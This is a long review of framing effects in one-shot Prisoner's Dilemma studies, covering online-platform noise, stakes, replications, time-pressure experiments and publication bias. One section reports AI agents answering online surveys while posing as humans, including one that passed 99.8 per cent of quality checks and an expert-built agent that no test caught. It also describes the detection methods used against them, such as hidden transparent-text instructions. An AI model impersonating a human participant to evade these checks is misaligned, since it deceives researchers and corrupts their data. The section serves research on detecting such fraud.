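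Comparing all five groups changes the advice to researchers. In 2021 the laboratory beat both online platforms at detecting the difference between the two dilemmas on a fixed budget, despite its cost. In 2023 the CloudResearch list beat the laboratory because its much larger sample outweighed its smaller effect. The choice of MTurk workers therefore mattered a great deal. Of the 548 workers in the unfiltered sample, 162 were also on the CloudResearch list. About 19 per cent of those 162 were noisy, which implies that about 70 per cent of the other 386 were. CloudResearch does not disclose how it vets people, so outsiders cannot tell whether its criteria also favour a particular kind of player.

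### What noise does to a framing effect

If a share *n* of participants answer at random, those participants cooperate half the time under every frame, so the measured gap between two frames is (1 − *n*) times the true gap.

When about half of participants cooperate, a researcher needs roughly 4/*d*² people per frame for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap *d*. A gap of 20 points therefore requires about 100 people per frame (4/0.04). If *n* is 0.19, the gap falls to 16 points and requires about 150 people per frame. If *n* is 0.6, it falls to 8 points and requires about 625. The table also gives the cost per frame at the prices Gupta and colleagues paid.

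| Group | Noisy share | A 20-point gap becomes | People per frame | Cost per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 14% | 17 points | 135 | $3,000 |
| CloudResearch list | 16% | 17 points | 140 | $460 |
| Prolific | 19% | 16 points | 150 | $650 |
| MTurk, unfiltered | 60% | 8 points | 625 | $1,900 |

At the revised noise of 55 per cent, a study on MTurk would need about 500 people per frame. A single-game study would cost less than these figures, but the ranking would probably stay the same.

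People who always take the first option fit the same formula if the order of options is the same in both frames, since they do not react to the words either. They do shift the overall cooperation rate, because they all cooperate if cooperation comes first.

The starting gap of 20 points has to be the gap among attentive participants, because noise has already shrunk the published gaps. If the Stockholm students' answers were as noisy as the Pittsburgh students', their label effect of 18.5 points would be nearly 22 points among attentive students. The same effect would then appear as about 17 points on Prolific and 9 on unfiltered MTurk in 2021.

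The MTurk noise estimate should not be applied to every older study. If 60 per cent of answers were random, cooperation could not average more than 70 per cent, even if every attentive participant cooperated. Three of Engel and Rand's eight groups cooperated more than that, so their sample was probably much more attentive. With that much noise, their groups of about 100 would also have had little chance of detecting the market effect. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of MTurk data fell shortly before the pandemic.

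The formula also assumes that people who ignore the payoffs ignore the words, which may be wrong. A participant might read the title "Community Game" but skip the payoff table, because comparing four pairs of numbers takes more effort. That participant could make mistakes in the no-conflict games and still respond to the frame, perhaps more than someone who does the arithmetic. Noise would then shrink a framing effect by less than the formula predicts. Researchers could test this by giving participants in a framing study the no-conflict games after the main choice and checking whether those who fail them respond to the frame.

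### Earlier comparisons and low stakes

The first comparisons between MTurk and the laboratory were reassuring. In a 2010 preprint, Horton and colleagues had 113 workers play a Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels. Cooperating cost 40 cents and gave the other player 80, and 55 per cent cooperated. They compared this with the finding from many laboratories that cooperation is well above zero. This was a weak test, because workers clicking at random would also have passed it by cooperating half the time.

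In their other, stronger test, 189 workers read either a Bible passage about charity or a text about three species of fish before playing the same game. The religious passage raised cooperation only among people who said they had had an experience that convinced them God exists. Random answers would produce that pattern only by chance.

Researchers worried more about the low pay than about inattention. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) randomly assigned 756 MTurk workers to play one of four games, either for points alone or for up to a dollar on top of a 40-cent fee. All had answered every comprehension question correctly.

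| Game | Effect of adding $1 stakes |
|---|---|
| Dictator game | Giving fell from 43.8% to 33.2% |
| Ultimatum game (one player proposes a split, the other can reject it) | Offers rose from 46.1% to 49.7%, borderline significant |
| Trust game | No significant effect |
| Group contribution game | No significant effect |

Average behaviour was also close to what laboratories had found with larger sums. Dictators playing for money gave 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent across 616 earlier experiments.

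None of the games was a Prisoner's Dilemma, though the group contribution game, in which four players shared a doubled pot, came closest. Each of the eight experimental groups had about 95 people. If contributions varied as much as transfers did in Capraro's experiments, the comparison could have missed an effect of about 11 points. Amir and colleagues compared $1 stakes with no stakes, not with the $10 or $20 of a typical laboratory session, so the claim that low stakes are harmless rests partly on comparisons between separate studies.

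In the ultimatum game, more people gave inconsistent answers when no money was at stake, accepting a low offer but rejecting a higher one. Real stakes may therefore make participants more attentive even when they don't change the average answer, which matters for framing studies with hypothetical payoffs, such as Deutchman and Sullivan's.

### Playing with a fellow worker

Participants in a "neutral" online game usually still get one piece of context, that their partner is another worker on the same platform. Horton and colleagues told their participants this. In *Turkers of the World Unite*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) found that MTurk workers gave more in a dictator game to another MTurk worker than to a stranger from outside the platform.

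So cooperation between two MTurk workers probably overstates how people treat strangers in general, and a sense of shared membership may help explain why many online participants cooperate whatever it costs them. If workers already see each other as members of a group, the word "community" could have less room to raise cooperation, and a market story more room to lower it. Engel and Rand's results fit that pattern, but they also fit the idea that people read the game as teamwork. Telling half the participants that their partner comes from outside the platform would separate these explanations.

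Online experiments, unlike laboratory ones, may also pair partners only after both have chosen, and a player might care less about someone who is not there yet. Evans and colleagues (2021) compared live matching with matching afterwards in *No effect of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data). They found that the timing did not affect cooperation.

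This helps one-shot studies, because participants drop out during live matching. Horton and colleagues point out that people can leave an online experiment far more easily than a laboratory one, and that a comparison between versions is no longer valid if one version drives more people away. A frame that mentions betrayal or prison might do this. They suggest giving everyone the same dull but well-paid task first and assigning the versions only afterwards, so that anyone who quits loses the fee for the work already done.

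### Repeat players and false identities

In 2010 Horton and colleagues thought that workers with several accounts were a negligible threat. They had looked for accounts that shared an internet address and found very few. They also thought automated scripts were trivially easy to spot in anything longer than a yes-or-no question.

The trade has since become more professional. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, the researcher Leib Litman describes social networks where people swap advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts where people buy and sell MTurk worker IDs. Litman found that many apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little or no English.

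Such participants are a particular problem for framing research because someone who can't read the story can still make a choice, and will be counted as unaffected by the story. A no-conflict game would detect some of them, but it would miss those who understand a table of dollar amounts but not the word "collude".

Repeat participants cause a different problem, because a person who has played the Community Game and later meets the same payoffs as the Wall Street Game may notice what the researcher is testing. Capraro's rule of keeping only each person's first choice handles this within one research group, but it can't identify people who have played for other groups or people with two accounts.

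### Answers written by language models

Fraud of this kind needs a person to click through the survey, but language models can now complete surveys without one. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that does this. It passed 99.8 per cent of data-quality checks in 6,000 trials, including logic puzzles and instructions to give a particular answer. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed such checks to catch careless people, whereas language models follow instructions reliably.

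Westwood's program shows that machines can answer surveys, but not how often they do. For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to participants from seven online sources. They kept the five tests failed by many of the agents but by fewer than 2 per cent of the in-person participants. One flagged people who typed too fast, too evenly or hardly at all. Another was a reverse shibboleth, a question that is easy for a language model and too hard for most people. Two used instructions in transparent text, which a machine reads and a person cannot see.

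| Source | Participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some of those who fail the tests are people, who may paste text or look up answers at home. The failure rate on Prolific was not significantly different from the rate in person. The tests caught every agent that had general instructions to avoid detection. One expert, who knew the tests in full and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. This expense protects the platforms, but only until such agents become cheaper to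 run.

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues ranked the platforms similarly but found much lower rates, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). They flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood objects that Prolific paid for the study and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool. The objection is fair, but the independent survey by Zhang and colleagues also found the lowest rate on Prolific and by far the highest on MTurk.

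The MTurk responses that Gordon's team flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots the team tested did better than people on nearly all measures. Gordon therefore suspects that old-fashioned scripts, rather than chatbots, produced the flagged responses. If so, most of the bad MTurk data of early 2026 was the sort of noise that Gupta and colleagues had measured earlier.

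Amazon announced it would close MTurk "following an assessment", but did not say what the assessment had found. The closure also ended the vetted list of MTurk workers that had done best in the five-way comparison.

Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", but an ID check does not establish who writes the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, which quotes that phrase, describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of Prolific participants copied or pasted something, or tried to, on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons. Zhang and colleagues accept that their tests may miss people who answer with a chatbot's help. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a participant could paste the payoff table into a chatbot and ask what to do.

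### Why machine answers are worse than noise

A capable language model would cooperate in both no-conflict games and pass the comprehension check, so the method Gupta and colleagues used would count it as an attentive person. Its answers would not be random either. If a share *m* of participants are machines, and the frame shifts cooperation by *g* among people and by *h* among machines, the observed gap is

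(1 − *m*) × *g* + *m* × *h*.

If people cooperate 20 percentage points more often in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game, and 10 per cent of the sample are bots, the observed gap depends on how the bots respond. It is 18 points if the frame does not affect them, and 28 points if they all cooperate in the Community Game and all defect in the Wall Street Game. Random answers can only shrink a gap on average, but bots trained on text about the Wall Street Game could enlarge it, or create one where people show none.

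Zhang and colleagues found a small example of such a bias when they asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among in-person participants. After they removed the responses that failed the tests, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person ratings.

Researchers can adapt the tests to a one-shot game, but the most effective one requires participants to type, and most of these games need only a click. Researchers could add an open question on a neutral topic for participants to answer by typing. Like a comprehension check, this question should come before the frame.

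Even a clean sample could behave differently if participants suspect that their partners are machines. In Stockholm, the community name had almost no effect when a computer chose for the partner. An online player who thinks the "other participant" is probably a bot may respond more like players in that condition, whatever the instructions say. Researchers could measure this suspicion by asking players, after they choose, how likely they think it is that their partner was a person.

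## Repeating online experiments to see whether they hold

A framing effect can appear by chance even when the participants are careful humans, and researchers have rarely run the same framing experiment twice. A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same materials and new participants, which helps to show whether the first result was due to chance. It can't show why the result occurs, because a flaw in the design will usually produce the same result again.

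### Twenty-six experiments from one journal

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 social science experiments that other researchers had run on MTurk. They searched the journal PNAS for MTurk experiments from 2015 to 2018 that reported at least one significant effect and looked feasible to repeat. They found 44 articles and dropped three that used unfamiliar methods or software that no longer existed. From each of the other 41, they took one significant result, chosen at random if there were several.

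The team used a betting market to choose which results to repeat. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each in tokens to bet on whether each result would replicate. The final price of a bet can be read as the traders' joint estimate of the probability of replication. The traders knew in advance that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. Without the random draw, nobody would have had a reason to bet on a study in the middle, because bets paid only on studies that were repeated.

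The repeats were run on MTurk with the original exclusion rules and an average of 1,018 participants, compared with 292 in the originals. This gave each repeat at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. A result counted as replicated if it was significant and in the same direction as the original.

| Studies | Market's average forecast | Replicated |
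|---|---|---|
| 12 with the highest prices | 86.6% | 10 of 12 |
| 12 with the lowest prices | 29.6% | 4 of 12 |
| 2 drawn at random | about 63% | 0 of 2 |
| All 26 | 58.5% | 14 of 26 (54%) |

The market forecast the results well for the studies with the highest and lowest prices. Its prices had a correlation of 0.51 with the outcomes, compared with 0.48 for a simple survey of the same traders. The market's correlation comes mostly from studies that the traders felt strongly about. Fifteen of the studies in the middle remain untested, so the replication rate for all 41 could be from 34 to 71 per cent.

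On average, the repeated effects were 45 per cent as large as the originals (0.25 standard deviations compared with 0.56). In a Prisoner's Dilemma where about half of participants cooperate, that would be equivalent to a framing effect falling from about 28 percentage points to 13. The 12 results that failed to replicate had effects only 3 per cent of their original size. The 14 that replicated had effects about 70 per cent of their original size, so the original estimates were about 1.4 times too large even for effects that seem real.

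MTurk itself does not seem to be the main reason for this. Holzmeister and colleagues compare their figures with those of three earlier projects, which mostly repeated laboratory experiments. The replication rates in those projects were 36 per cent for psychology, 61 per cent for economics and 62 per cent for social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, and the effects shrank to between 49 and 59 per cent of their original size. However, the MTurk replications screened workers by IP address before the experiment began, which many older studies did not do, and turned away 29 per cent of those who had accepted the task. The result therefore applies only to MTurk studies with similar screening.

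### Cooperation and wording among the 26

None of the 26 studies changed the name or wording of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a few came close to the subject. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues had argued in 2016 that people cooperate without weighing the cost in order to look trustworthy. Their study was one of the two picked at random, and the result did not replicate with 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. The team tested only one result from one of the article's several experiments, so the other findings may still hold. Halevy and Halali's 2015 finding that selfish third parties can promote cooperation between people in conflict did replicate, but adding a third party changes the game and not just its description.

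A 2015 finding that economic inequality makes richer people less generous failed to replicate with 3,653 participants. The repeated study most closely related to framing was Baldwin and Lammers (2016), which had found that conservatives respond better to environmental messages that compare the present with the past. The traders ranked this study among the 12 least likely to replicate. The published sample sizes and test results imply that its effect was close to zero when the experiment was repeated.

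These cases are too few and too varied to give a replication rate for framing effects. More generally, original results with higher p-values replicated less often (a correlation of −0.40), and the earlier projects found much the same. Several of the online wording effects have p-values in that higher range, such as Engel and Rand's market story (p = 0.011 and p = 0.034) and the moral questions of Capraro and colleagues (p = 0.023).

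### Three dollars or 300 cents

Researchers have run direct laboratory replications of some claims about framing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation* (2009), Furlong and Opfer reported that players cooperated more when payoffs were in cents rather than dollars. Changing the reward for mutual cooperation from $3 to 300 cents, and the other payoffs to match, raised cooperation from less than 10 per cent to around 30 per cent.

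Furlong and Opfer started from the finding that the brain represents numbers roughly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a player weighing the $3 for mutual cooperation against the $5 for defecting on a cooperator would compare ln 3 with ln 5, a ratio of 0.68. With the same payoffs in cents, the ratio of ln 300 to ln 500 is 0.92, so the two payoffs would seem more alike and defecting would be less tempting.

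Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, point out that the argument depends on which payoffs the player compares. A player who compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection should cooperate more when payoffs are in dollars. The rule also breaks down for sums below one dollar, which most online games pay, because their logarithms are negative.

Kagel and Schley first tested the claim using economists' usual design for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. At Ohio State University, 114 students played each other for money, with a 75 per cent chance after each round that the match would continue. The payoffs appeared as small numbers such as 3 or large ones such as 300, with exchange rates that made them worth the same. Cooperation was 65 per cent with the small numbers and 58 per cent with the large ones, the opposite of the original result, but the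 difference was far from significant.

They then used the original software, in which each student played 80 rounds against a computer that copied the student's last move. About half of the 99 students played for money, and the rest played for pretend money, as in the original.

| Students | Payoffs in cents | Payoffs in dollars | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 64% | 56% | 8 points |
| Unpaid | 42% | 33% | 9 points |

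Neither gap was significant, but both were in the original direction. Together they give a gap of about 9 points, estimated from the p-values, with a margin of error of about 12, so this replication alone does not exclude the original gap of about 20 points. Adding the first study lowers the estimate to about 5 points, with a margin of about 11, which excludes the original gap. The unit probably matters much less than Furlong and Opfer found, if it matters at all. All of this evidence comes from repeated games, where a player also has to think about what the partner will do next.

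### Are quick choices more cooperative?

Engel and Rand explained cooperation in neutral games with the social heuristics hypothesis, the idea that cooperating is a habit people drop when they stop to think. Some of the best-known evidence for it came from experiments by Rand, Greene and Nowak in 2012, in which people in groups of four contributed more to a common project when they had to decide within 10 seconds than when they had to wait at least 10 seconds.

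*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the laboratory version in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the plan, and each laboratory registered its procedure before it began. Each participant had $4 or a similar sum in local currency.

The result depends on how the analysis treats people who broke the timing instructions. In the 21 laboratories, 66 per cent of those told to hurry took too long, while 7.5 per cent of those told to wait answered too soon. The table gives the difference in contributions between the hurried and waiting groups, as a percentage of the most each person could give.

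| Participants in the analysis | 2012 experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |

Bouwmeester and colleagues treat the first row as the main result because random assignment makes the two groups comparable only if everyone stays in the analysis. Suppose a third of people decide quickly by nature and give 75 per cent of their money, while the other two thirds decide slowly and give 59 per cent. If hurrying has no effect, both groups give 64 per cent on average. If the researcher then removes the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 75 per cent. Almost everyone in the waiting group stays in, so a gap of about 11 points appears even though hurrying did not change how much anyone gave.

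Including everyone in the analysis has the opposite weakness, because an instruction that most people fail to follow may have little effect. The margin of error runs from −2.6 to 1.9 points. If hurrying affected only the 34 per cent who met the deadline, a true effect on them of up to about 5 points would still fit the data, which is much less than the 10 points in the second row.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* summarises Rand's reply. He was glad that the result among participants who kept to the time limit matched the 2012 result, but he accepted that the lack of an effect among all participants "does raise important questions". He considered the data ambiguous, since either a real effect or the selection of quick people could have produced them, and offered further analyses in favour of a real effect.

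Replications on MTurk had already failed. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), by Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, reports several failed attempts and a possible explanation. In a 2013 survey, the median American MTurk worker had already taken part in 10 group contribution games, and people who have learned that defecting earns more may no longer feel an initial impulse to cooperate. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because it could explain almost any failure on the platform.

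A later study, *Is intuition really cooperative?*, tried to stop participants from breaking the time limit and reports that quick choices are more cooperative. But it also notes that, of 27 earlier time-limit studies, none of the 12 by groups unconnected with the original researchers had found a positive effect. The hypothesis is therefore still open, but it supports Engel and Rand's reading of neutral games less strongly than it seemed to in 2014.

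### A wording experiment that someone repeated online

Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, repeated an MTurk experiment on cooperative and competitive wording with 751 new workers. They used the same four-player group contribution game as Eriksson and Strimling, with 40 cents for each player. Some workers read about a group and its "common project", while others were told to "compete with 3 other opponents". Under each wording, half the workers had to decide within 10 seconds and the other half had to wait before deciding.

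Competitive wording lowered contributions overall in the original experiment by Rand, Newman and Wurzbacher. Cone and Rand don't report whether it did so again. They concentrate on time pressure, which raised contributions under the competitive wording (p = 0.014) but not under the cooperative wording (p = 0.375). Among workers who had to hurry, contributions were higher under the competitive wording than under the cooperative wording.

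This makes it doubtful that competitive wording lowers cooperation in every condition. The two experiments are also hard to compare directly because Cone and Rand changed the competitive instructions to match the cooperative ones more closely. The earlier version declared a winner at the end, which gave players another reason to keep their money. If the wording effect did weaken, some of the effect in the first experiment may have come from the prospect of winning.

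Cone and Rand kept everyone in the analysis, including the 36 per cent of hurried workers who were too slow, so the selection of quick people can't explain their result. The 21 laboratories used the cooperative wording and found no effect of time pressure, which is compatible with Cone and Rand's result because they found none under that wording either. But Rand was an author of both MTurk experiments, and results like their interaction (p = 0.018) often shrink when others repeat the experiment.

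### Why an average of published effects would be too large

A pooled estimate combines many experiments and gives the larger ones more weight, so a chance result in any one of them matters less. There appears to be no pooled estimate of how the name of a Prisoner's Dilemma affects cooperation. Gerlach and Jaeger's *Another frame, another game?* (2016) surveys the kinds of theory that might explain framing effects in economic games.

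The Cooperation Databank could provide such an estimate. It holds results from experiments in English, Chinese and Japanese, which experts have coded for 275 variables, and users can run their own pooled analyses online. According to Balliet, Spadaro and colleagues, it covers studies from 1958 to 2017, so an analysis would include the Stockholm experiments but not the later work by Columbus and colleagues. Researchers have pooled a great deal of evidence on the structure of these games. *Institutions and cooperation*, for instance, analyses nine structural features and finds that communication and the power to reward or punish raise cooperation the most.

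Flage (2024) combined 39 experiments on give and take frames, with 7,262 decisions, in *Taking games*. Dictators were more generous when they could take money from the other person than when they could give it. The Cologne dictator results do not contradict this, because there were too few dictators to show a small difference. But people in the Cologne Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated much less in the take frame, which is the opposite effect, so a pooled estimate from one game is a poor guide to the other.

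Even a careful pooled estimate can be badly wrong if journals prefer significant results. Suppose a friendlier name for the game raises cooperation by 5 percentage points, and many teams each test it with 100 people per name. Their results will scatter around 5 points, but only gaps of about 14 points or more will be significant. About one team in ten will find such a gap by luck, and those gaps will average about 17 points. If journals publish only these results, the pooled estimate will be more than three times too large. Adding more experiments of the same kind will make the estimate look more precise but bring it no closer to 5.

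If journals accept every significant result and one in five of the rest, the bias is smaller and the published average falls to about 9 points. Larger samples reduce the bias more. With 1,000 people per name, about six teams in ten would find a significant gap, and their average gap would be between 6 and 7 points.

One sign of publication bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, and the label experiments follow that pattern. The gap in cooperation was 30 to 40 points or more in Liberman's study, which had about 24 players under each name, and 18.5 points in Stockholm, with about 112. It was 10.7 points for Columbus and colleagues, whose two studies had 1,615 participants in total. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the studies. For example, Liberman's players expected further rounds, and the Stockholm students knew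 that they were playing other students.

As a rough guide, if the Stockholm gap were real and shrank as much as the average result that replicated in Holzmeister and colleagues' study, it would fall to about 13 points. If it shrank as much as the average across all 26 studies, it would fall to about 8. Columbus and colleagues found 10.7 points, which is between the two.

### What a direct replication would need

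Nobody seems to have run a preregistered direct replication of the Community Game and Wall Street Game comparison in a one-shot game on an online platform, including in 2025 and 2026. Columbus and colleagues came closest, but they used slightly different names, and their second study did not show the effect.

The rule that Holzmeister and colleagues used to choose their sample sizes can show how large such replications should be. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting two thirds of the original effect, the researcher multiplies the original sample by

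(4.86 / *z*)²,

where *z* is the original effect divided by its standard error. A result that only just passes the usual test has a *z* of 1.96 and needs about six times as many people. The table applies the rule to four results from earlier sections.

| Original result | Participants | Needed for a replication |
|---|---|---|
| Community or Stock Market name, Stockholm | 224 | about 630 |
| Market story or neutral wording, Engel and Rand | 204 | about 750 |
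| Moral question or none, Capraro and colleagues | 257 | about 1,200 |
| Gain or loss wording, Deutchman and Sullivan | 1,400 | about 4,500 |

These sample sizes are affordable for the first three, since each person plays one short game, but they may still be too low. If the true effect is less than two thirds of the published one, as it was on average in the 26 replications, the chance of detecting it falls below 90 per cent.

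The MTurk experiments can no longer be repeated exactly because the platform has closed. A researcher would have to use Prolific or a similar service, and if the effect vanished there, it might be unclear whether the first result was due to chance or the new participants were different. Testing the same participants on a framing effect that has appeared many times before, such as the one in Tversky and Kahneman's question about lives saved and lives lost, would help separate these explanations. If they showed that effect but not the effect of the game's name, the researcher would have less reason to think that the change of participants explained the missing effect.
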